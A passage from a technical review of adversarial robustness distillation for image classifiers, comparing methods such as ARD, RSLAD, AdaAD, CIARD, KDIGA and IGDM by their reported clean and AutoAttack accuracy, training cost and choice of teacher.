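| AKD (2022) | $\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x'), y)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x'),\, \beta p_T(x') + (1-\beta) y)$ |
| AdaAD (2023) | $\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x') \parallel p_S(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p_T(x') \parallel p_S(x'))$ |

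The ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD formulas follow an appendix by Lee and Chung. Huang and colleagues put the student's output first in each divergence, which is strictly a different loss, but each method compares the same outputs in both papers. Maroto and colleagues' Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD) mixes the teacher's output on the attacked image with the true label, in proportions set by $\beta$.

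Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD) uses the teacher's soft labels in both steps, the attack and the training. Suppose the cat photograph has the soft label 0.72 cat, 0.20 fox, 0.06 dog and 0.02 rabbit, and a perturbation makes the student swap the fox and rabbit probabilities. The swap doesn't increase the loss that ARD's attack maximises, because the probability of the true label is still 0.72. It does increase the loss that RSLAD's attack maximises, because the divergence from the teacher's output rises from zero to about 0.41. RSLAD therefore trains the student on perturbations that move its prediction away from any part of the soft label. Goldblum and colleagues had already tried an attack that maximised a KL divergence, and reported lower clean accuracy with no gain in robustness. Later comparisons are more favourable to this kind of attack, though not uniformly.

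**Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD)** keeps ARD's attack but gives the teacher's signal less weight where the teacher appears unreliable. Even a robust teacher misclassifies some attacked images, and according to Huang and colleagues' account of IAD, its predictions become less reliable as training goes on and the attacks on the student change.

**AdaAD** (Adaptive Adversarial Distillation), Huang and colleagues' own method, makes the largest change. Its attack uses gradients from both networks to search the permitted region for the point where student and teacher disagree most, and the student then learns to match the teacher's output at that same point. In the toy example the disagreement is $20x_2$, so the attack changes only $x_2$. Once the student's coefficient on $x_2$ reaches zero, the two classifiers agree everywhere and the loss is zero. Under ARD, the same student would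 still have a nonzero loss, because its score at the attacked point would be 1.7 and the target 2.

Huang and colleagues argue that this difference partly explains why other methods lose clean accuracy. ARD and RSLAD hold the target constant over the region around an image, which pushes the student to be smoother than a good classifier should be. A robust teacher's output varies within that region, and AdaAD lets the student's output vary with it.

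They tested the argument by enlarging the region used in training from 8/255 to 32/255, while still evaluating at 8/255. The methods they compared with AdaAD fell below 60% clean accuracy and below 40% under AutoAttack. AdaAD's clean accuracy barely changed, and the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 distilled from a WideResNet-34-10 rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, slightly above the teacher's 51.79%. Closer imitation alone cannot explain why the student exceeded its teacher, since a perfect copy would have exactly the teacher's robustness. The student must differ from the teacher in ways that improve robustness, but the experiment doesn't identify them.

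### The same teacher in two sets of experiments

Huang et al. and Lee and Chung both distilled a WideResNet-34-20 with 86.03% clean accuracy and 57.71% AutoAttack accuracy into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Comparing their results shows which differences between methods appear in both groups' experiments. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255.

| Method | Huang and colleagues | Lee and Chung |
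|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, no teacher | 82.95% / 47.69% | 84.27% / 40.85% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.00% / 49.21% | 82.70% / 46.46% |
| ARD | 84.03% / 48.07% | 85.57% / 48.78% |
| IAD | 84.71% / 49.85% | 84.64% / 48.67% |
| RSLAD | 83.52% / 48.66% | 84.12% / 50.58% |
| AKD | 83.22% / 49.26% | 84.51% / 49.03% |
| AdaAD | 85.58% / 51.37% | 85.10% / 52.43% |

ARD scores about the same in both columns, but it beats PGD adversarial training by 0.4 points in one and 7.9 in the other, nearly all because the baseline's score differs. Huang and colleagues stopped adversarial training early, while Lee and Chung trained every network for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), which probably exposed the baseline to robust overfitting. ARD scores about one point below TRADES in the first column and about two points above it in the second.

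This suggests that some of the benefit credited to robust teachers is really protection against robust overfitting, which early stopping can also provide. Huang and colleagues found some evidence of this protection when they plotted how the adversarial loss varied as they changed a network's weights in random directions. Under PGD adversarial training, the loss became steadily more sensitive to these changes between epochs 100 and 180, a pattern that earlier work had linked to robust overfitting. Under AdaAD, its sensitivity stayed almost the same.

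AdaAD is the only method that comes first in both columns, by about 1.5 points in one and 1.9 in the other. The order of the others is unsettled, since IAD is second in Huang and colleagues' experiments but last of the five in Lee and Chung's, where RSLAD is second. Repeated runs of a method in Lee and Chung's other CIFAR-10 experiments typically vary by 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The choice of teacher can also matter more than the choice of loss. With some of the most robust teachers available, a ResNet-18 trained with any of the five methods scores below TRADES.

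### Clean accuracy and the second teacher

All the students in that comparison classify between 83% and 86% of unattacked images correctly, whereas Goldblum and colleagues' ordinary ResNet18 reached 94.75%. One cause is that the students learn from the outputs of a robust teacher, which itself misclassifies about 14% of unattacked images. Another is that the training objective requires a student's output to stay constant around each image.

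An obvious way to improve clean accuracy is to add a term that matches the teacher on clean images, and RSLAD and AdaAD both allow for one. Lee and Chung note that researchers usually set its weight to zero because the term reduces robustness more than it improves clean accuracy. A robust teacher also can't transfer more clean accuracy than it has.

Two-teacher methods bring in an ordinary network to supervise the clean images. In MTARD (Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation, 2022), the student minimises

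$$\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(x),\, p_{\mathrm{clean}}(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(x'),\, p_{\mathrm{robust}}(x')\big),$$

where $p_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{robust}}$ are the outputs of the ordinary and the robust teacher. The first teacher supervises only unattacked images and the second only attacked ones, and the method adjusts the balance during training.

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) saw two weaknesses in this arrangement. The teachers give the student conflicting guidance, and the robust teacher becomes less accurate as the student's attacks change. Their method, CIARD (Cyclic Iterative Adversarial Robustness Distillation), therefore adds a "push" term that rewards the student for differing from the ordinary teacher on attacked images which that teacher gets wrong. After 50 of the 300 training epochs, CIARD also starts retraining the robust teacher on the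 current attacked images, at a low learning rate.

Their experiments used an ordinary ResNet-56 with 93.18% clean accuracy and a TRADES WideResNet-34-10 with 84.92%. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Teachers | ResNet-18 student | MobileNetV2 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 1 | 84.11% / 50.93% | 83.43% / 49.50% |
| RSLAD | 1 | 83.99% / 53.94% | 83.20% / 53.25% |
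| MTARD | 2 | 87.36% / 50.83% | 89.26% / 44.16% |
| CIARD | 2 | 88.87% / 51.70% | 89.51% / 47.67% |

CIARD's ResNet-18 beats ARD's on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Compared with RSLAD's, it is 4.9 points more accurate on clean images but 2.2 points less accurate under attack. With the smaller MobileNetV2, CIARD gains 6.3 points of clean accuracy and loses 5.6 under attack. RSLAD is also more robust than CIARD under PGD for both students on CIFAR-100. Lu and colleagues rank CIARD first on CIFAR-10 because they score each method by the plain average of its clean and robust accuracy. That average weights the two equally, which would be an odd choice for a system likely to be attacked.

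A second teacher still appears to be a better way to improve clean accuracy than true labels. Goldblum and colleagues' ARD MobileNetV2, trained with a 10% weight on true labels, reached 86.58% clean and 41.16% robust accuracy. CIARD's MobileNetV2 is 2.9 points higher on clean accuracy and 6.5 points higher on robust accuracy, and its robust teacher has the same architecture, training method and clean accuracy as the ARD teacher. The training schedules differ, so the comparison is only rough.

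Most of CIARD's improvement in clean accuracy seems to come from using two teachers. The ResNet-18 student reaches 87.76% without the push term or the retraining, and 88.86% with both. Together, these additions also raise robust accuracy under a second version of PGD from 53.84% to 54.54%. Under the version of PGD in the table, CIARD beats B-MTARD, a rebalanced successor to MTARD, by only 0.02 points for ResNet-18 and 0.11 for MobileNetV2.

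Lu and colleagues' main results omit AutoAttack but include Square Attack, a random search that is one of AutoAttack's four attacks. CIARD's ResNet-18 keeps 80.03% accuracy against it. But Lu and colleagues allowed the attack only 100 queries per image, whereas Lee and Chung allowed 5,000, so this figure is weak evidence of worst-case accuracy.

Takahashi and colleagues compare three distillation methods under AutoAttack. Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD) uses one robust teacher and also trains the student to match that teacher's internal features on attacked images. The other two methods extend IBD. Double Distillation adds an ordinary teacher that supplies the soft labels for clean images, and Joint Distillation also trains the student to match the ordinary teacher's internal features. All three students are ResNet-18 variants trained on CIFAR-10 with the same settings.

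| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBD, one teacher | 83.25% | 51.81% |
| Double Distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Joint Distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% |

The second teacher added about 0.8 points of clean accuracy and left robustness essentially unchanged. In another setup, with a longer training attack and less regularisation, it again added about 0.8 points but reduced accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 points. These changes are much smaller than CIARD's, possibly because Takahashi and colleagues put 90% of the weight for matching outputs on attacked images and 10% on clean ones. The weighting determines how much robustness a developer gives up. Neither their experiments nor CIARD's show a large gain in clean accuracy while matching the robustness of the best one-teacher method.

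Small students benefit least. Takahashi and colleagues varied the student from about half the teacher's size down to a forty-sixth. The two-teacher students kept up with IBD when they had at least a quarter of the teacher's weights, but lost robustness faster below that. They attribute this to a small network having less room for what two very different teachers supply. The MobileNetV2 results for CIARD fit this. The limitation matters because the usual reason for distilling is to get a small network.

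### What the attacks cost

Adding attacks makes distillation much slower. Goldblum and colleagues needed 41.06 hours to train a MobileNetV2 with ARD, almost the same as for adversarial training and eight times as long as for clean distillation. The teacher adds almost no time to ARD because it processes only unattacked images, so a developer can compute its outputs once and store them.

Shorter attacks make training faster but the student less robust. With the TRADES teacher, cutting the training attack from 10 steps to 4 lowered robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.49% and raised clean accuracy from 82.63% to 84.28%. Goldblum and colleagues built a faster version, Fast-ARD, which goes over each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the student's weights. It took 5.15 hours and reached 37.07% robust accuracy, far above the 21.69% that clean distillation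 got from the same teacher in the same time. They report 38.21% or slightly higher for their best cleanly distilled MobileNetV2, which had the ResNet18 as its teacher, yet they describe the Fast-ARD student as more robust.

Involving the teacher in the attack takes much more compute. Lee and Chung measured training speed and peak memory on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. The last column shows the time for a full 200-epoch run, calculated from their speeds.

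| Method | Epochs per hour | Peak memory | Time for 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 17.76 | 4.7 GB | 11 hours |
| RSLAD | 10.93 | 4.7 GB | 18 hours |
| IAD | 10.93 | 4.7 GB | 18 hours |
| AdaAD | 1.23 | 26.8 GB | 163 hours |

AdaAD's extra points of robustness thus take about fourteen times as long as ARD's training and almost six times the memory. Every step of its attack needs a backward pass through the teacher, which is usually the larger network, so the cost grows with the teacher's size. Lee and Chung reduce it in their own method by computing the teacher's gradient once, at the original image, and using a straight-line approximation for its output nearby:

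$$f_T(x+\delta) \approx f_T(x) + \langle \nabla_x f_T(x),\, \delta \rangle .$$

This makes training nearly four times faster than AdaAD, at 4.83 epochs an hour, with similar memory use. The approximation relies on adversarially trained networks being close to linear around each image.

This extra computation is repeated for every student, because the attacks target that student's own weights. With ARD and its successors, a developer can therefore no longer do the slow training just once, on the teacher. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) tries to avoid this repetition by training one large network that contains more than $10^{19}$ smaller ones, all sharing its weights. It first trains the full network with TRADES, then uses it as the teacher for the smaller networks, with RSLAD's loss. This distillation starts by varying only the width of the layers, then adds variation in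 the number of layers, and finally in the number of channels inside each block. Picking the smaller networks at random from the start instead left even the most accurate one about 13 points below a separately trained ResNet-50. *ProARD* reports a sixtyfold reduction in computation, though the saving depends on how many different students a developer needs.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images of 32 by 32 pixels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Lee and Chung's ARD student reached 19.90% accuracy under AutoAttack and their AdaAD student 22.11%, against 13.33% for TRADES without a teacher. Shao and colleagues found that ARD did not converge in their setup on full ImageNet. This is a reason not to assume that the CIFAR results carry over to that scale, though one failed setup doesn't show that ARD cannot work there.

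## Matching the teacher's input gradients

Adversarial distillation uses repeated attacks on an image to measure how the student behaves near it. The input gradient contains some of the same information. If the student's gradient matches a robust teacher's at every training image, the two networks should respond similarly to small perturbations, even if no attacked images are used in training. For example, the toy classifiers $2x_1$ and $2x_1 + 20x_2$ have the same output wherever $x_2 = 0$, but their gradients differ by 20 in the $x_2$ component. A penalty on that difference would correct a student that clean distillation leaves unchanged.

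*What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) describes an early version of this idea, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM). A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the teacher's gradients from the student's. The student trains on ordinary images, with one penalty when the discriminator can identify its gradients and another on the squared difference between its gradients and the teacher's. On CIFAR-10, the best student had 88.7% clean accuracy and 43.0% under 100-step PGD, compared with 87.25% and 45.3% for the same network after adversarial training. In the CIFAR-100 runs, an epoch took 347 seconds with IGAM and 815 with adversarial training.

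### The KDIGA loss

Knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), the method Shao and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no discriminator. It adds one term to the usual distillation loss:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{CE}}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(p_S(x), y\big) + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^\tau(x) \,\|\, p_S^\tau(x)\big) + \lambda_{\mathrm{IGA}} \big\| \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(p_S(x), y) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(p_T(x), y) \big\|_2 .$$

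The first two terms are those of clean distillation, again with a weight of 0.5 each. The third penalizes the Euclidean length of the difference between the gradients of the two networks' losses at the same unattacked image. On CIFAR-10 each gradient has 3,072 entries, one for every pixel value. The penalty's weight is 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and about 7.8 on ImageNet.

Each training step runs a batch of images through both networks and computes the label loss of each and the divergence between their outputs. A backward pass through each network, down to the pixels, gives the two input gradients. The program then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum of the three terms. Because the third term already contains a gradient, this adjustment requires a second derivative, which measures how each weight affects the student's sensitivity to each pixel. This makes a step slower than in clean distillation,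 but the method needs only a single gradient calculation in place of the roughly ten rounds of attack in ARD.

### When a perfect student inherits robustness

A network is robust at $\epsilon$ if no perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$ changes its prediction on any image in the dataset. Shao and colleagues' first proposition states that if the teacher is robust at $\epsilon$, so is any student with zero KDIGA loss on every image in the dataset. The proof assumes that both networks are linear over the whole perturbation region around each image.

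It starts from the outputs. With zero loss, the student and teacher give the same logits and probabilities at $x$. For either network, the gradient of the label loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of its logits $z_k$:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)\, \nabla_x z_k ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The probabilities agree, so the weights in the sum agree as well, and a zero gradient penalty means that

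$$\sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\big) \big(\nabla_x z^S_k - \nabla_x z^T_k\big) = 0 .$$

From this, Shao and colleagues conclude that the student's and teacher's gradients are equal for every logit. Linearity then extends the match from the image to its surroundings:

$$z^S(x+\delta) = z^S(x) + \langle \nabla_x z^S(x), \delta \rangle = z^T(x) + \langle \nabla_x z^T(x), \delta \rangle = z^T(x+\delta).$$

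The student therefore makes the teacher's prediction throughout the region, including at any point an attacker might choose.

The proof assumes that a perfect student has zero loss, but it also requires the weights $p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$ to be nonzero, which contradicts that assumption. The label loss is zero only if the student gives the true class a probability of exactly 1, which is impossible with finite logits. Even if it were possible, every weight would be zero, and the sum would vanish whatever the gradients were.

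Dropping the label term removes the contradiction, but with three or more classes the gradient differences can still cancel. Suppose the cat photograph has the soft label 0.72 cat, 0.20 fox, 0.06 dog and 0.02 rabbit, and that in some direction the student's fox logit rises 30 units faster than the teacher's while its dog logit falls 100 units faster. Their contributions to the sum are $0.20 \times 30 = 6$ and $0.06 \times (-100) = -6$, so the gradient penalty is zero. But a step of 0.05 in that direction raises the student's fox logit by 1.5 relative to the teacher's, which is more than the cat logit's initial lead of 1.28, so the student can predict "fox" where the teacher still predicts "cat".

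With two classes this can't happen, and the argument holds once the label term is removed. With more classes, the student would have to match the gradient of every logit, which takes one backward pass per class, so ten on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet.

Local linearity is easier to defend for the teacher than for the student. Many networks are piecewise linear, but each piece may be much smaller than the perturbation region. In *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, Lee, Cho and Kim (2023) added random noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images and measured how much of a network's output a linear approximation missed. It missed only 1.2% to 1.6% for three adversarially trained teachers, but for a network trained on ordinary images, the share it missed kept growing during training. KDIGA's student also sees only ordinary images. In addition, an attacker can search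 for perturbations where the approximation is worse than under random noise.

Shao and colleagues describe the result as preserving "certified robustness". A certificate is normally a guarantee computed for a particular network and image. KDIGA computes no such guarantee, and its penalty uses the gradient at only one point. The training method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) is closer to the usual meaning. It calculates lower and upper limits on each of the student's internal features over a box of perturbed inputs, then penalises the largest distance from the teacher's features that those limits allow.

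### A bound without assumptions

The second proposition applies to any student and teacher, however the student was trained. For every perturbation $\delta$ within the limit $\epsilon$,

$$\big|\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x+\delta), y) - \mathrm{CE}(p_T(x+\delta), y)\big| \le \gamma_S + \gamma_T + \mathrm{CE}(p_S(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(p_T(x), y) + \epsilon\, \big\| g_S - g_T \big\| ,$$

where $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the input gradients of the two losses. The left side is the gap between the student's and teacher's losses under attack. If it is small and the teacher's loss stays low, the student's does too.

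The terms $\gamma_S$ and $\gamma_T$ measure curvature. Each is the largest error, anywhere in the perturbation region, of a straight-line approximation to that network's loss:

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big| \mathrm{CE}(p(x+\delta), y) - \mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) - \langle \delta, \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) \rangle \big| .$$

To derive the bound, Shao and colleagues replace both losses with linear approximations and account for the error in each. At the clean input, the approximations differ by at most the sum of the two clean losses. The difference between their gradients adds at most the gradient mismatch times the radius. KDIGA's training objective includes the gradient mismatch and the student's clean loss, but no term for curvature.

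The table shows the student's terms, measured on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and its clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD, measured on the full test set. Curvature and robust accuracy are measured at 8/255. The MobileNetV2 students and the WideResNet teacher (56.68% robust accuracy) are the same as in the clean-distillation experiments. The last two rows combine KDIGA with ARD, aligning the gradients on either clean or attacked images.

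| Training | Curvature | Clean loss | Gradient mismatch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no teacher | 21.691 | 0.364 | 4.099 | 91.82% | 0.00% |
| Clean distillation | 10.286 | 0.218 | 1.958 | 92.56% | 5.97% |
| KDIGA | 4.914 | 0.235 | 0.587 | 93.03% | 17.81% |
| ARD | 3.034 | 0.261 | 0.569 | 91.65% | 20.73% |
| KDIGA with ARD, clean gradients | 2.421 | 0.228 | 0.339 | 92.22% | 25.85% |
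| KDIGA with ARD, attacked gradients | 2.442 | 0.285 | 0.377 | 90.67% | 27.50% |

Compared with clean distillation, KDIGA reduces the mismatch between the student's and teacher's input gradients by 70% and halves the curvature of the student's loss. ARD has no gradient term, yet its student matches the teacher's gradients about as closely as KDIGA's does, and its loss is less curved. Training on adversarial examples seems to align gradients as a side effect.

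The bound is too loose to guarantee anything about these students, since the curvature of the KDIGA student alone contributes 4.9, and a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only about 2.3. The bound also depends on the choice of norm. When an attacker can change every pixel value by $\epsilon$, the effect of a gradient difference is up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of its absolute entries. Shao and colleagues instead measured Euclidean length, which can be up to 55 times smaller for 3,072 entries. The KDIGA student's mismatch adds 0.02 to the bound by their measure but could add as much as 1.0 by the correct one. The figures still help with diagnosis, since they suggest that curvature is the main thing KDIGA leaves uncorrected.

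### How much robustness KDIGA transfers

On CIFAR-10, KDIGA roughly triples the robust accuracy of clean distillation, from 5.97% to 17.81%, and slightly improves clean accuracy. The student's robust accuracy is still almost 39 points below its teacher's. Shao and colleagues call KDIGA's robustness comparable to ARD's, which is fair at 8/255, but at 4/255 ARD reaches 49.49% robust accuracy and KDIGA 30.16%.

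KDIGA's loss still gives half the weight to true labels, which lower robustness in both clean distillation and ARD. Goldblum and colleagues' cleanly distilled student, trained without true labels from what may be the same teacher, reached 21.69% robust accuracy. It was more robust than KDIGA's student, but its clean accuracy was seven points lower. Leaving out the labels therefore improved robustness more than adding the gradient penalty did. KDIGA might also do better without labels, but Shao and colleagues did not test this.

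PGD with 20 steps may also overstate the robustness of students trained this way. One of Chan and colleagues' IGAM students fell from 32.4% accuracy at 20 steps to 18.7% at 100, while their adversarially trained network lost only 0.6 points.

The ImageNet tests of KDIGA use 1,000 test images and the same adversarially trained ResNet50 teacher, ResNet18 student and perturbation limit of 0.003 as the clean-distillation runs. Under 40-step PGD, the student's accuracy rises from 1.5% with clean distillation to 37.5% with KDIGA, compared with 59.4% for the teacher. Most of this gain remains under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where the student reaches 31.9% and the teacher 42.5%. Clean accuracy falls from 66.3% with clean distillation to 54.2% with KDIGA.

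With perturbations limited to 0.01 (about 2.6/255), the student's accuracy is 9.2% under PGD and 3.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.0% and 30.0% for the teacher. This is consistent with a method that matches the student's input gradients to the teacher's at each image but doesn't constrain the student's behaviour farther from the image.

A larger student helps only a little. With perturbations limited to 0.003, a ResNet101 student reaches 44.7% accuracy under PGD, and a ResNet50 reaches 42.2%. The ResNet50 is 17 points below its teacher, which has the same architecture, so limited capacity can't explain the gap. Training lasted only 50 epochs, and Shao and colleagues expected longer runs to do better. They also used KDIGA between convolutional networks and transformers.

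### Matching features on mixed images

Another way to avoid attacks is to match what happens inside the two networks. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, did this on mixed images, such as a blend of 70% of one photograph and 30% of another, with the labels blended in the same proportions. Each layer of a convolutional network produces many channels, each of which responds to a particular pattern across the image. Their method takes the largest value in each channel at the end of a block of layers and lists these values in a vector $a_i$, which shows which patterns the network found. The student minimises

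$$\sum_i \left\| \frac{a_i^T}{\|a_i^T\|_2} - \frac{a_i^S}{\|a_i^S\|_2} \right\|_2^2$$

alongside the soft-label and true-label losses, both on mixed images. Training needs no backward passes beyond the usual ones.

The method draws on an earlier finding that adversarial examples activate channels that ordinary images seldom activate, and that adversarial training suppresses this activation. Awais and colleagues prove that a student's loss under attack is at most its loss on mixed images. The experiments are better evidence than this theorem, which covers only two-class problems and a student with the same structure as its teacher, and concerns the networks' outputs instead of the channel values that the method matches.

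A large student, a WideResNet-34-10, reached 90.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.93% under AutoAttack. The same architecture trained with TRADES had 84.92% and 53.08%, and the most robust adversarially trained network in the comparison had 85.36% and 56.17%. Most of the student's robustness came from channel matching, which still gave 48.38% accuracy under PGD without soft labels or mixed images, whereas soft labels alone gave 0.21%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student reached 33.63% under 100-step PGD at the usual perturbation limit of 4/255, about two points more than a fast form of adversarial training.

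The advantage of gradient matching over adversarial training disappears as the student gets smaller. The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255, with a WideResNet-28-10 teacher.

| Student | Size relative to teacher | MixACM | Adversarial training, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-5 | 25% | 48.75% | 47.74% |
| WideResNet-16-5 | 12% | 36.95% | 48.11% |
| WideResNet-10-1 | 0.2% | 1.15% | 38.85% |

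The smallest student has similar clean accuracy either way, about 67%, so it learned the task and lost only the robustness.

Lee and Chung describe IGAM, KDIGA and MixACM as methods that replace the attack in training and "inherently sacrifice robustness". They did not test this claim, but published results for small students support it. A MobileNetV2 trained with KDIGA has 17.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, the same architecture reaches 49.23% with adversarial training alone and 54.96% with the paper's attack-based distillation, although its clean accuracy is 11 to 13 points lower than KDIGA's. MixACM's results with large students suggest that "inherently" is too strong.

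### Adding gradient information to adversarial distillation

KDIGA and ARD worked better together than either did alone, which suggests using gradients alongside attacks. The Indirect Gradient Distillation Module (IGDM), from Lee and colleagues, adds a loss term to an existing adversarial distillation method. The training program already has a perturbation $\delta$ from its attack on the student. IGDM runs both networks on $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$ and compares how much their outputs change between the two:

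$$D\big(f_S(x+\delta) - f_S(x-\delta),\; f_T(x+\delta) - f_T(x-\delta)\big),$$

where $D$ is a measure of difference such as the KL divergence. If a network is close to linear around $x$, the change in its output is about $2\langle \nabla_x f(x), \delta \rangle$, so matching the changes matches the gradients along $\delta$. The attack finds new directions as the student changes, and over many steps the gradients come to agree more widely. The comparison covers the output for every class, so differences between classes can't cancel as they can in KDIGA's penalty.

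This indirect route works better than comparing gradients pixel by pixel. Lee and colleagues added a direct gradient penalty to ARD on CIFAR-100 and tried 13 weights. The best raised AutoAttack accuracy from 24.77% to 25.33%, while IGDM raised it to 28.79%. Large weights brought the gradients closer but lowered both clean and robust accuracy. In 2019, Chan and colleagues' squared-difference penalty had also worked poorly alone, giving 3.9% accuracy under PGD without the discriminator and 21.7% with it. Shao and colleagues' direct penalty added five to seven points to ARD, but true labels had already weakened that ARD student.

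The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 students before and after Lee and colleagues added IGDM. The teachers score 38.83% on CIFAR-100 and 56.94% on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with IGDM | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 24.77% | 28.79% | 49.49% | 50.20% |
| IAD | 25.15% | 27.76% | 50.09% | 51.09% |
| AKD | 25.09% | 28.86% | 48.04% | 50.87% |
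| RSLAD | 26.76% | 29.78% | 52.13% | 53.10% |
| AdaAD | 28.06% | 30.32% | 52.79% | 54.02% |

Clean accuracy stays about the same or rises. On CIFAR-100, adding IGDM to plain adversarial training gave 29.16% AutoAttack accuracy, more than any of the five distillation methods without it. IGDM can also make AdaAD faster to train. If the training attack leaves out the teacher's gradients, AdaAD's AutoAttack accuracy falls to 25.62%, but IGDM brings it back up to 29.34%, and an epoch takes 3.4 minutes instead of 10.6.

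Lee and Chung, whose paper has the same first author as IGDM's, later found smaller gains when they distilled 15 teachers into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. IGDM beat AdaAD by 0 to 1.25 points, with a median gain of 0.2. For the CIFAR-10 teacher in the table above, the gain was 0.21 points, compared with 1.23 in the original paper. With the most robust of the 15 teachers, IGDM's student averaged 44.94% under AutoAttack, below the 46.46% that TRADES achieved without a teacher.

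## Why a more robust teacher can give a less robust student

Lee and Chung took adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and distilled each into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows four of these teachers, each labelled by the first author of the paper that introduced it. All four students were trained with RSLAD, which uses the teacher's soft labels in both the attack and the training. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255 unless another attack is named.

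| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student compared with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | +5.75 |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | +4.48 |
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | −2.39 |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | −5.38 |

The Bartoldson teacher is almost 17 points more robust than the Chen teacher, yet its student is 8 points less robust than the Chen teacher's student. Goldblum and colleagues observed in 2019 that the more robust of two teachers can produce the less robust student, but they trained those students only on ordinary images.

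Adversarial distillation includes a form of adversarial training, so a student's score alone doesn't show how much the teacher contributed. The last column compares each student with a ResNet-18 that Lee and Chung trained with TRADES and no teacher, which reached 46.46%. The students of the Chen and Rebuffi teachers scored higher than this, and the students of the other two teachers scored lower. Plain PGD adversarial training on true labels gave 40.85%, almost the same as the Gowal student, so the Gowal teacher's soft labels helped little more than the true labels did.

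The size of the benefit depends on the baseline. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) got 49.23% from a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, nearly three points more than Lee and Chung did. Training length probably explains some of the difference. Zi and colleagues trained their network for 100 epochs, and when they trained for 300, its final robust accuracy was 47.59%. Against the 49.23% baseline, the Chen teacher adds 3.0 points and the Rebuffi teacher adds 1.7.

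### The capacity-gap explanation

Zi and colleagues were the first to describe the effect systematically. They used RSLAD, a method they introduced in the same paper, to distill six teachers of increasing size into a ResNet-18.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 50.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 50.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 50.80% |
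| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.86% | 50.49% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% | 50.27% |

The student's robustness peaks with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher and then declines, although the teachers keep improving. Zi and colleagues called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, meaning that the larger teachers were too complex for the student to learn from.

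The decline is only 1.2 points, far less than the 11-point spread among Lee and Chung's four students. Zi and colleagues also used TRADES for the four smaller teachers but took the two largest from another group, which had trained them differently, so the drop could be due to the training method as much as to the number of weights.

Lee and Chung's full set of 15 teachers includes several with the same architecture, which helps separate the two. The next table gives the average robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students across six distillation methods.

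| Teacher architecture | Weights | Teacher's robust accuracy | Students' average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 55.54% | 45.37% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 59.53% | 48.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 61.55% | 41.81% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 63.38% | 42.05% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 67.73% | 48.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 266.8 million | 64.20% | 50.20% |
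| WideResNet-70-16 | 266.8 million | 65.87% | 48.18% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 266.8 million | 70.69% | 46.40% |

The four WideResNet-28-10 teachers are the same size, but their students differ by almost seven points. The ResNet-18 teacher has the same architecture as the student, so there is no capacity gap, yet its students average below TRADES and almost five points below the students of a teacher 24 times larger.

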